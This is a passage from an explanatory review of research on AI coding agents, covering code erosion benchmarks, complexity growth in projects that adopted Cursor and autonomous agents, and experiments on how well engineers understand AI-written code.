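Agents in the main experiment had no human partner and no indication that anyone cared about structure. Real teams can ask for better code, so Orlanski and colleagues tested two other prompts on three GPT models. In an "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting and other bad habits. In a "plan-first" prompt, they told it to plan, write a simple solution, check it, and then refactor.

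Both prompts produced cleaner code. With GPT 5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 under the anti-slop prompt and to 0.29 under the plan-first prompt, both below the human average. But the code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, much as it had without the prompts. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved from start to finish. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average, and the share of checkpoints fully passed fell by 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt.

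Starting with better code helps even if the rate of decay doesn't change. At 1.3 points per checkpoint, GPT 5.5's code under the anti-slop prompt would take about twenty more checkpoints to become as eroded as the code it writes without that prompt, although no problem in the benchmark is long enough to test this.

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested a more persistent form of feedback. Whenever an agent changed some code, a tool measured the edited functions, listed those with a complexity above 6, and prompted the agent to simplify them. Agents in a comparison group received general advice about readable code just as often, but no measurements. The researchers ran four smaller models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems and on two other benchmarks.

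With general advice alone, final erosion averaged 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the complexity reports, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for every model. The reports added little for Claude Haiku 5.5, because repeated advice had already lowered its erosion to 0.05. On a benchmark of updates to established projects, the reports changed erosion by only a few thousandths, because most of the code in those projects already existed.

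So the decay in SlopCodeBench can be avoided even when agents extend their own work. An instruction at the start of a round apparently has less influence than a specific complaint about a function the agent has just written. The complaints also take no human time, which weakens the argument about accountability.

It is harder to tell how much simpler the code became, because agents can satisfy the tool by cutting long functions into pieces. Chapados and colleagues checked this by recalculating erosion with every single-caller function merged back into its caller. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. But the total number of branches in those models' programs also fell by 14% to 21%, which splitting alone can't achieve. The researchers also reviewed 20 of the largest improvements by hand and judged that 17 had divided the code into named,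 testable concepts. The programs probably became somewhat simpler and much more finely divided. The number of hidden tests they passed didn't clearly change.

The type of feedback matters. When Chapados and colleagues reported only which new lines had no tests, three of the four models produced more eroded code than they did with general advice alone. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that repeated requests to refactor also do little. Only 7% to 21% of the resulting changes were structural, such as moving code or extracting a function from a longer one, and the agents consistently added more code than they removed. By contrast, agents that received the complexity reports revisited about nine in ten of the functions listed.

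Another experiment suggests that the original design limits what instructions can do. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), instructions changed how agents arranged code in only one of two architectures, while an AI reviewer that considered which pieces belonged together changed the arrangement in both. SlopCodeBench's erosion measure gave the opposite result from the study's main structural comparison of the two architectures, which is a reason not to rely on a single score.

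### Whether the decay makes the next change harder

SlopCodeBench's programs are small. One of the larger ones, the circuit simulator with the four sorting functions, had a little over 5,000 lines, while company codebases can have millions. Erosion can't keep rising in the same way at that scale, because it can never exceed 1 and many of the agents' programs were already at 0.7. Chapados and colleagues expect poor structure to do more damage in larger systems, where a change can affect more code, but they have no benchmark that could test this.

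Within the benchmark, erosion barely predicted the agents' pass rate at the next checkpoint, with a correlation of −0.02. Line count was a better predictor, at −0.21, and also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint much better than erosion did. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, found something similar when they gave agents 33 tasks in matched clean and messy versions of the same code. Clean code made no difference to whether agents completed the tasks, though they left a smaller footprint when working in it. People might find eroded code much harder to work with than agents do, since an agent can reread a 240-line function in seconds, but neither experiment had people extend the code.

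The most direct test of how agents' code affects later changes is Pan, Zhang and colleagues' *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026). They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 real Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code for the earlier changes and once from the agents' own code. In nearly 2,000 paired attempts, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. The gap was 14 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass.

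Nearly all of the gap came from bugs the agents had left behind. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code already failed some of the earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with all tests passing. Where the starting code passed its earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better with their own code than with the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), so structure had no measurable harmful effect of its own. However, poor structure had little time to build up in these short histories. A typical change by the original developers was 17 lines long, and half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines.

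Other benchmarks from 2026 are less reassuring. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their code through a series of 98 development goals, and according to Orlanski and colleagues, pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared how well agents could build on earlier pull requests by agents and by people. It concluded that agents' code creates maintenance problems that compound as later work extends it. Inherited bugs, which Pan and colleagues separated from the effects of structure, may explain some of the disagreement between the benchmarks.

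## What happens to complexity in real projects that adopt AI tools

The agents in SlopCodeBench worked alone on small programs, and nobody sent bad code back to them. In a real project, people choose which tasks to give an AI, review at least some of the code it writes, and may clean it up afterwards, so complexity could rise less than it did in the benchmark. Several research groups have checked this by comparing public projects that adopted AI tools with similar projects that didn't.

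### Difference-in-differences

Most codebases become more complex over time, so comparing adopters before and after they started using AI would be misleading. Difference-in-differences corrects for this with a comparison group. Suppose total complexity rises by 50% in six months in adopting projects and by 20% in similar projects without the tool. Without the tool, the adopters would presumably have reached 1.2 times their starting level. They reached 1.5 times, so the estimated effect is a 25% increase in complexity (1.5 ÷ 1.2 − 1).

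The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool the adopters would have changed at the same rate as the comparison group. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed at similar rates before adoption. The check would miss a team that adopts an AI tool in the same month it starts building a major feature. The feature would add complexity with or without AI, but the method would attribute all of it to the tool.

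Projects also adopt tools in different months, which makes the tools' effect harder to estimate. The main studies of AI tools handle this by fitting a model only to months in which a project was not yet using the tool. The model estimates each project's usual level and a trend over calendar months that all projects share. The researchers then use it to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without the tool. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted figures.

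### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 806 public GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor code editor between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched each one with up to three projects, 1,380 in all, that used the same main programming language and whose recent activity made them about equally likely to adopt Cursor. The match was imperfect, since adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests at the time of adoption and the comparison projects averaged 266. Difference-in-differences removes constant gaps like this one, but not differences in how fast the projects were already changing.

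The researchers counted a project as an adopter if its codebase contained a Cursor configuration file. Such a file shows that somebody tried the tool, but not that the whole team used it or kept using it. Projects without one may also have used AI, since chatbots and code completion often leave no trace. The study therefore measures the effect of visibly adopting Cursor compared with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included some AI use.

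They measured complexity with SonarQube, which calculates a cognitive complexity score. Like the cyclomatic score, it counts decisions, but it adds a penalty for each level of nesting. Three if-statements in a row score 3. If each is nested inside the one before, they score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because a reader has to keep the outer conditions in mind while reading the inner ones. The cyclomatic score is 4 in both cases. SonarQube also produces static analysis warnings, which flag likely defects or poorly constructed code without running it.

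Cursor's effect on speed was large and brief. He, Miller and colleagues estimate that adopters added 281% more lines than expected in the first month and 48% more in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings and complexity stayed high for the full six months that the researchers tracked. On average, warnings were 30% higher than expected and total cognitive complexity was 42% higher. (The paper's discussion mentions a 25.1% rise in complexity, but its results table gives 41.6%.)

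Most of the new warnings were about untidiness. In a convenience sample, the average project's new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 a month after adopting AI tools, and those about leftovers such as unused variables and commented-out code rose from 7 to 23. Security warnings were rarer but roughly doubled, from 1.8 a month to 3.8. Warnings about the misuse of other software's functions fell from 18 to 13, perhaps because the AI made fewer mistakes with those functions than the programmers did. These are before-and-after counts with no comparison group, so ordinary growth explains some of the increase.

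The complexity result depends partly on the statistical method. In an appendix, He, Miller and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other versions of difference-in-differences. An older one gave a 26% rise in complexity. The other, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters before averaging, gave a statistically insignificant 4% fall. The researchers note that many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects, which makes this version less precise. But its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −23% to +20%, so imprecision doesn't easily explain the gap between this estimate and the 42% rise. The researchers advise caution about the quality results, but the increase has other support, since it was larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also wrote at least 80% of the commits.

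### How much of the rise comes from size

A codebase's total complexity rises whenever someone adds a function with a decision in it, so much of the 42% could come from adopters having more code. To account for this, He, Miller and colleagues fitted a second model that relates each project's monthly complexity to its size, its complexity the month before, and whether it had adopted Cursor.

Size explained most of the change. A codebase that grew by 10% became about 8.5% more complex, whether or not the project used Cursor. With size held constant, adopting Cursor raised complexity by a further 9% but had no significant effect on warnings. This suggests that Cursor users got more warnings because they had more code, with about as many problems per thousand lines as before.

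The two models' estimates, 42% and 9%, are hard to reconcile fully. The paper lists lines of code as a control in the first model too, so the 42% should already be partly adjusted for size. Part of the gap may arise because the second model also controls for the previous month's complexity. Its 9% is therefore an immediate effect, which could build up over several months of use.

A separate study, *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), supports a modest figure. It found 1,888 open-source projects that had adopted a coding agent and analysed the 603 that had a real history before adoption. It measured complexity per function, which doesn't automatically rise as a codebase grows. This increased by about 11% on the cognitive measure in Python projects and by 3% to 4% on the cyclomatic measure across all languages. The paper describes the 11%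 as a quarter of the earlier estimate, but that estimate was for the whole codebase. The 11% is close to the 9% that remained in the Cursor study once size was held constant.

Complexity in these projects grew about in proportion to the code, and AI added perhaps a tenth on top. The premise that complexity rises at least as fast as size therefore roughly holds, but without the runaway growth that Brooks expected. Most of the extra burden on a team would then come from the amount of code rather than from how convoluted it is. However, these complexity scores don't measure the interactions between parts that Brooks had in mind.

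Xu and colleagues also tested whether more complex code discourages people from joining a project. The number of new contributors did not fall significantly after a project adopted an agent, and newcomers were as likely to stay as before. This held even in the groups of projects where complexity had risen, so at this scale the increase doesn't seem to keep people out. These results are only weak evidence of how well the newcomers understood the code.

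### Whether complexity slows later work

If complex code is harder to change, a team that speeds up with AI may later slow down. This is difficult to test because complexity may slow a team down, and adding a lot of code also creates complexity.

He, Miller and colleagues dealt with this using a dynamic panel model, which follows many projects over many months. They used complexity from two and three months earlier to predict current complexity, and kept only the predicted part. Since next month's work can't affect code that a team wrote months ago, any remaining link is more likely to run from complexity to speed. This is only valid if the older complexity has no separate effect on later output, and the model passed the standard statistical tests for that. Leaving out the minor terms, the result was:

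log(lines added next month) = −0.718 × log(complexity) + 1.044 × (1 if using Cursor) + 0.869 × log(codebase size)

Because both variables are in logarithms, doubling complexity multiplies the next month's output by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, so the team adds 39% fewer lines. The paper's text gives 64.5%, but that doesn't follow from the coefficient in its table. By the same calculation, doubling the number of warnings, which has a coefficient of −0.588, reduces output by about a third.

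These estimates are for a codebase of fixed size, but a codebase rarely doubles in complexity without growing. For the 9% increase in complexity that remained after controlling for size, the predicted slowdown is only about 6%. If the whole 42% counted as extra complexity, the slowdown would be about 22%. Either figure would matter to a team that plans its work closely, but neither is large enough to explain why the speed gain vanished after two months. In the model, Cursor alone multiplies lines added by about 2.8, and complexity would have to reach 4.3 times its original level to cancel that gain.

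He, Miller and colleagues think the gain more likely faded because many developers were excited by Cursor at first, then became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor files. The model suggests that complexity slows a team only weakly, if at all. This matters for accountability because a stronger effect might have slowed the team before the code got too far ahead of it.

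### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

Cursor users in early 2025 mostly worked alongside the AI. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used almost the same method to study agents that write whole pull requests, such as OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests, which are better evidence of real use than a configuration file. Most of the projects adopted agents in mid-2025.

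The researchers split the adopters into 401 projects with no trace of an earlier AI code editor and 117 that had used one before their first agent. The table compares both groups with the Cursor study, and "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (n.s.) | +36.3% | +3.1% (n.s.) |
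| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (n.s.) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (n.s.) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (n.s.) | +7.9% (n.s.) | −0.9% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues summarise these results as a rise of roughly 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, about midway between the figures for the two groups. Speed increased only in projects that were new to AI. Six months later, those projects were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected, so their gains lasted much longer than those of the Cursor adopters. In projects where developers had already used an AI editor, output rose briefly and then fell below the expected level.

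Projects in the last column became 43% more complex without adding significantly more lines, which would mean that the code itself had become more tangled. But agents can't have caused all of the rise, because complexity was already significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request. The group also had only 73 comparison projects. The result for projects new to AI is firmer, and their extra complexity came with a great deal of extra code.

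Averages like these may hide differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked which of the same projects had files in the codebase with instructions for AI tools, such as coding rules or a description of the architecture. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 53% in those without these files and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% without the files and by 14% with them. The projects with instructions also added more code, so their complexity per line must have risen less.

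There are several reasons to doubt that a few pages of instructions can halve the growth in complexity. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating and acknowledge that teams that write such files may also review code more strictly or use better models. They classified projects by the files present in November 2025, so some teams may have added the instructions after complexity had already changed. Judging by the published standard errors, the gap between 53% and 27% could also be due to chance.

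The rest of the evidence doesn't clearly support the idea either. Every adopter in the Cursor study had a configuration file, because the researchers used those files to identify adopters, and the complexity of their code still rose by 42%. Most projects that had used an AI editor before agents also had such files, and their complexity rose by 43%. In a separate group of company codebases, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams committed 74% of these files once and never changed them. A file that nobody revisits is closer to the one-off instructions in SlopCodeBench than to the repeated complexity reports, which worked much better.

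### Copying and refactoring

The controlled studies found little or no increase in duplicated code, whereas the company GitClear reports a steep one. GitClear sells tools that analyse code, so it benefits when managers worry about code quality. Its June 2026 study with GitKraken, another maker of developer tools, covered 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to Mackay (2026), in *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?*, an article written for a software-quality firm, the study found that:

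- refactoring had fallen by 70%
- duplication of blocks of code had risen by 81%
- constructions that hide errors had risen by 47%

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted and that projects reused existing code much less than before AI. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that AI tends to create a new package whenever someone wants something. This resembles the copying in SlopCodeBench.

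The company's earlier reports describe the same trend. *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covered 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024 and found that copied code had overtaken moved code for the first time. GitClear treats moved code as a sign of refactoring, because programmers often move code so that several parts of a program can share it. *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that the share of moved or refactored code fell from 25% in 2021 to below 10% by the end of its data.

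These figures show that programming changed as AI spread, but without a comparison group they can't separate AI's effect from other changes over the same years, such as which projects were active and who was working on them. GitClear's January 2026 study can't isolate AI's effect either. Heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users and 9 times as much code that was soon rewritten or deleted, but GitClear attributes part of that difference to the kind of developer who uses AI most.

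Even so, an 81% rise in duplication could be consistent with the small effects in the controlled studies. GitClear examines changes to code, while SonarQube examines the whole codebase, most of which is old. Suppose 5% of a codebase is duplicated, and a team adds 10% more code, of which 9% is duplicated. The duplication rate is 80% higher in the new code than in the old, but the rate for the whole codebase rises only from 5% to about 5.4%. That is a 7% increase, the same as in the Cursor study and too small for that study to distinguish from chance. If the team keeps adding code like this, the rate for the whole codebase will slowly approach 9%.

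The drop in refactoring may matter more in the long run. Under Lehman's law, complexity increases unless people work to contain it, and refactoring is most of that work. Refactoring also refreshes people's knowledge of old code. If a team stops doing it because AI makes it quicker to write new code than to rearrange existing code, the team loses both benefits. None of the controlled studies measured refactoring directly, so GitClear's 70% figure remains a warning sign that needs independent confirmation.

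### Companies and newer models

All the difference-in-differences results on complexity come from open-source projects, where contributors are often volunteers who can drop a frustrating tool. Companies can require people to keep using it, which might make both the extra speed and the extra complexity last longer, but they can also insist on testing and review. Cursor has published results from organisations that were already customers when it made its agent the default. Merged pull requests rose by 39% relative to organisations that weren't using Cursor, while the rate of reverts did not change significantly and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. Cursor has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the flat revert rate matches the result at the company that set out to double its pull requests.

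*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs, and in some comparisons were less likely to. This is compatible with the rise in complexity, since a change can work correctly and still add another branch to an overloaded function.

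The tools in these studies are also old by current standards, since the Cursor data ends in August 2025 and the agent data in November 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can refactor on request, so the extra complexity for a given amount of code may have shrunk, although structural erosion hasn't improved consistently on SlopCodeBench. But the amount of code has probably grown, because stronger agents write more with less help. If size accounts for most of the complexity, a model that wrote average code in much larger quantities would still leave its team with a much more complex system.

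SonarQube's score may also be an unreliable measure of how difficult AI-written code is. He, Miller and colleagues note that such measures were designed for code written by people, and may overstate the problem where the code looks complicated but a machine can easily check it. Easy machine checking would help a team that relies on it, but engineers who are expected to explain the code would still have to read every branch.

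## How well engineers understand code that AI wrote

An engineer who reads all of a program's code can work out what it does, but may still not know why it works that way or what a change would break. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this knowledge, which he called a theory of the program, is the main thing programmers produce. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the job it does and why each part is the way it is, and can see how a new request fits in.

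Naur thought that documents could not fully convey this theory. He described a team that extended another team's compiler. The new team had full documentation and could ask the original authors for advice, but several of its proposals were patches that ignored what the design already made possible. The original authors spotted these at once and suggested simpler solutions. In Naur's terms, a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory disperses, even if the program keeps running, because nobody left can change it intelligently. People can then consult the original authors, or discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

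Naur assumed that somebody once had the theory of the program. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, argues that this no longer holds if an agent writes the code and an engineer accepts it without working out how it works. The theory may then never form, and there is no original author to consult. Regenerating the code is easy, but Ginac thinks it doesn't solve the problem, because rewriting only helped when a person had to think the problem through. Storey is more hopeful and suggests that a team might rebuild its understanding by having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or a different design. How well engineers understand the code probably depends a lot on how many of the design decisions they make themselves. Neither Ginac nor Storey reports testing these ideas.

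Engineers who know a system can also lose track of it. In an invented example, Ginac describes an engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months, she approves a series of AI-generated changes to it that all pass their tests. When customers start seeing duplicate charges, she goes straight to the check that prevents them and finds it working. One of the changes had moved the step that gives each payment its identifying key, so every retry now looked like a new payment. Her theory of the system had been correct but was now out of date. Ginac has no data on how often this happens, and admits that the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that newcomers fail to form a theory.

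### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt: technical debt in the code, cognitive debt in people's heads, and intent debt in missing or outdated documents. She describes a student team on her entrepreneurship course that stalled in the eighth week because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. The code may also have been messy, so the case doesn't cleanly separate the debts, but it shows how a team can mistake one for another.

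One kind of debt can also lead to another. Suppose an online shop limits orders to 40 items because of a courier contract. If nobody writes the reason down, the team has intent debt. Once the people who remember the contract have left, the team no longer knows whether it can remove the limit, which is cognitive debt. An engineer who needs to accept a larger order then adds a special case to be safe, which is technical debt. Storey recommends that teams record their decisions when they make them, along with the reasons and the options they rejected, because the reasons can be impossible to recover later. If Naur was right, such records will help but can't replace people who know the system.

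Cognitive debt is a gap in a team's knowledge of a particular system, which is different from one person's loss of skill. (Some researchers also use the term for reduced mental engagement when individuals write with AI.) A team of excellent programmers can have a lot of cognitive debt if they have all just inherited the code. A team can also have little of it while one member's skills fade, if the others know the system well. A programming course could restore lost skills, but it couldn't teach anyone why the shop has a 40-item limit. The two problems interact, though, because less skilled programmers take longer to rebuild their knowledge of a system.

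### The truck factor

Teams have long worried about losing knowledge when a few colleagues leave. The truck factor, or bus factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave nobody who understands the code. If only two engineers understand a billing system, its truck factor is 2.

A common way to estimate the truck factor is to look at who wrote each file. With AI-generated code, the recorded author may be an engineer who submitted the file without ever understanding it. If an agent writes a billing module and the reviewer only skims it, the module could have a truck factor of zero on the day it merges, meaning nobody on the team understands it, even though the records suggest a factor of 1 or 2. Zero is the extreme case, however. Experiments suggest that people usually learn something about code they produce with AI.

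### Finding errors in AI-generated code

The most direct comparison comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). The researchers gave 35 students, academics and professional developers short Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote the program for one task by hand, used an AI chatbot to write the program for another, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors, such as a plus changed to a minus, in the first two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. The participants did not know beforehand that they would be tested.

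| | Wrote the code by hand | Produced it with the chatbot | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants took 20% less time with their own code than with the chatbot's and found 11% more of the errors. But they did much better with the chatbot's code than with code they had never seen, though this comparison is slightly uneven because the unseen code contained five errors and the other programs contained four.

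On tasks this small, the chatbot saved time overall. It cut average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while participants spent only half a minute longer searching for errors, although they also missed more of them. If people can find 66.9% of errors with no prior knowledge of the code, writing it by hand added 21.6 percentage points and using the chatbot added 13.1. By this rough estimate, both added about 0.9 points per minute of programming. Participants produced code 70% faster with the chatbot but got to know it no faster, as the premise about understanding predicts.

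Memory accounted for part of the gap. Participants said they had recognised 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% of those they found in the chatbot's code. Memories of exact lines may fade long before a team has to change the code, so the gap could shrink over the following months. The results may also depend on the model. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a small model from 2025, which failed one of the tasks on the first attempt every time they tested it. Five participants said that making mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for errors later, and a stronger model would give people fewer mistakes to learn from.

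### Agents compared with chatbots

Oertel and colleagues' participants had to copy code out of a chat window, whereas an agent edits the files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent based on GPT-4.1. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory.

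The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but they understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average agent user understood their code less well than nearly four-fifths of the chatbot users did. Agent users were worse at recalling what their code contained and at explaining what parts of it were for, but not clearly worse when Balepur and colleagues showed them a piece of it and asked what would happen if it changed. That question is the closest to maintenance, so the practical harm may be smaller than the large overall gap suggests.

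In a final task, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the restricted chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code. Good code can therefore partly make up for poor understanding, at least in a small program. The result also suggests that poor understanding will hurt teams more if agents let the code deteriorate. Agent users whose code was shorter and had fewer comments tended to understand it better, so wordy AI code may be harder to learn as well as slower to read.

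### Learning something new with AI

People who maintain code also need to understand the tools it uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most were professional or freelance developers. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

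Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a test, while those who didn't averaged 67%. (The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than the 17% it reports.) The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their requests. Anthropic, which published these findings on its own website, sells coding agents and so has no commercial reason to exaggerate them.

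Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
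| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the scores may reflect differences between the people as much as the methods they used. Members of the last group let the AI write the code and still understood the material well, but they took four and a half minutes longer than those who only delegated.

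The trial measured knowledge of a library that many programs could use, so it is evidence about skill more than about cognitive debt. It may also understate the effect of current tools. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of knowledge with agents, because chatbot users have to think about the task to ask for help. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarises another study with a similar result. In that study, AI nearly halved the odds of explaining code correctly, and it reduced understanding most on the tasks where it gave the most help.

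### Experiments that found no overall difference

Two smaller experiments used existing codebases and found no clear effect on average understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a sports application of 3,818 lines. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and 4.2 without it. On questions about the codebase, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

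This is weak evidence that Copilot did no harm. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the codebase when they started using the tool, which should have raised their second score. Qiao and colleagues point out that the scores did not improve.

In the other experiment, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with more than 240 files (*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, 2026). Eleven could use ChatGPT. On a scale from 0 to 1, average comprehension was 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without. The students then had to add a login feature with no outside help, and only three of the 21 managed it.

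Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hid large differences between people. They classified eight students as "AI-steered" because they depended on AI to understand the system or plan the change. These students scored 0.36, compared with 0.76 for the ten who insisted on understanding code before using it and 0.73 for the three who could do everything themselves. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used comprehension results to sort the students. Three of the AI-steered students had done the first task without AI, so some of them may simply have been struggling to understand the codebase.

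People might delegate anyway because it seems to help them finish the work. Four of the five AI-steered students with access to ChatGPT finished the registration feature, compared with three of the ten who insisted on understanding first. A company that rewards finished features would therefore have favoured the AI-steered students, who understood least.

### What people who kept their understanding did

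In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the participants who understood the code best tended to work with it more actively. The half who understood it better went from writing code back to looking at it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other half. They also spent twice as large a share of their time writing code. The half who understood it less well spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, three times the share in the first group.

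Balepur and colleagues found that agent users who accepted changes one file at a time scored 0.78 on comprehension, while those who accepted them automatically scored 0.62. Students who translated the requirements into technical instructions also scored higher than those who pasted the requirements in, 0.74 against 0.65. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants took longest to find errors if they had both copied the task description into the chatbot and kept most of the code it returned.

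None of these researchers assigned people to check their code, so careful checking may be a sign of ability as well as a cause of understanding. The students who reviewed each file had also scored higher on a quiz before the experiment, 71% against 60% for those who accepted changes automatically. Even these careful students fell short of the average for people who used the chatbot and wrote the code themselves. If that holds for working engineers, reading an agent's changes closely will preserve some but not all of their understanding.

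Storey expects people to overestimate what they know, citing research in which people who accepted AI answers uncritically became more confident even when the AI was wrong. Results from the programming experiments are more mixed. Balepur and colleagues' agent users recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. Oertel and colleagues found that people who rated their understanding higher found errors faster, although 18 of 33 reported no difference between their own code and the chatbot's. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One described this as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self. People who already know they are losing understanding need a reason or the time to regain it more than they need a warning.

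### What practitioners report

The experiments lasted at most a few hours and tested individuals, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025. Cognitive debt, however, is supposed to build up in teams over months. The best evidence of this buildup comes from engineers' accounts. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) collected such accounts from 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners.

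Engineers describe colleagues who can't explain code they have merged and teams that avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. Sometimes only a few people understand the most sensitive parts. One writer says a fault that once took ten minutes to fix can take four hours to investigate when nobody understands the system. Suggested remedies include making smaller changes, rotating responsibility for each part of the code, and having two people retype and discuss a complicated piece of AI-generated code. One engineer has an agent quiz developers about new code and block the code until they can explain it.

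Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who already believed there was a problem. Many were responding to a post by Storey, who co-wrote the review. The researchers didn't count how often each complaint appeared, and the accounts can't show how common the problem is.

If engineers' understanding is falling, teams should take measurably longer to recover from failures. Ginac predicts more specifically that automatic monitoring should still detect failures as quickly as before, but engineers should take longer to find the cause when the fault is in code nobody knows. This could happen even if the number of faults stayed the same, so the flat rates of reverts and fixes at the company that He and colleagues studied would not rule it out. Ginac has designed a study to test the prediction but has not run it.

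### Whether anyone ever understood the whole system

Case studies from 1988 by Curtis and colleagues, which Storey cites, support Goedecke's objection that nobody fully understood the largest codebases. They found that large systems depended on knowledge spread across many people. Developers have also long used libraries they didn't fully understand and copied solutions from the internet. If partial understanding was good enough for that code, it may be good enough for AI-generated code too.

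The usual reply is that an engineer who didn't understand the billing code could ask a colleague who did. There was usually someone to ask about a library too, though they might work at another organisation. Tavantzis and colleagues likewise say that a gap in one person's knowledge becomes a problem only when nobody else on the team can fill it. One practitioner in the review adds that some of an engineer's knowledge survives in notes and messages after they leave, whereas what an agent worked out disappears when its session ends.

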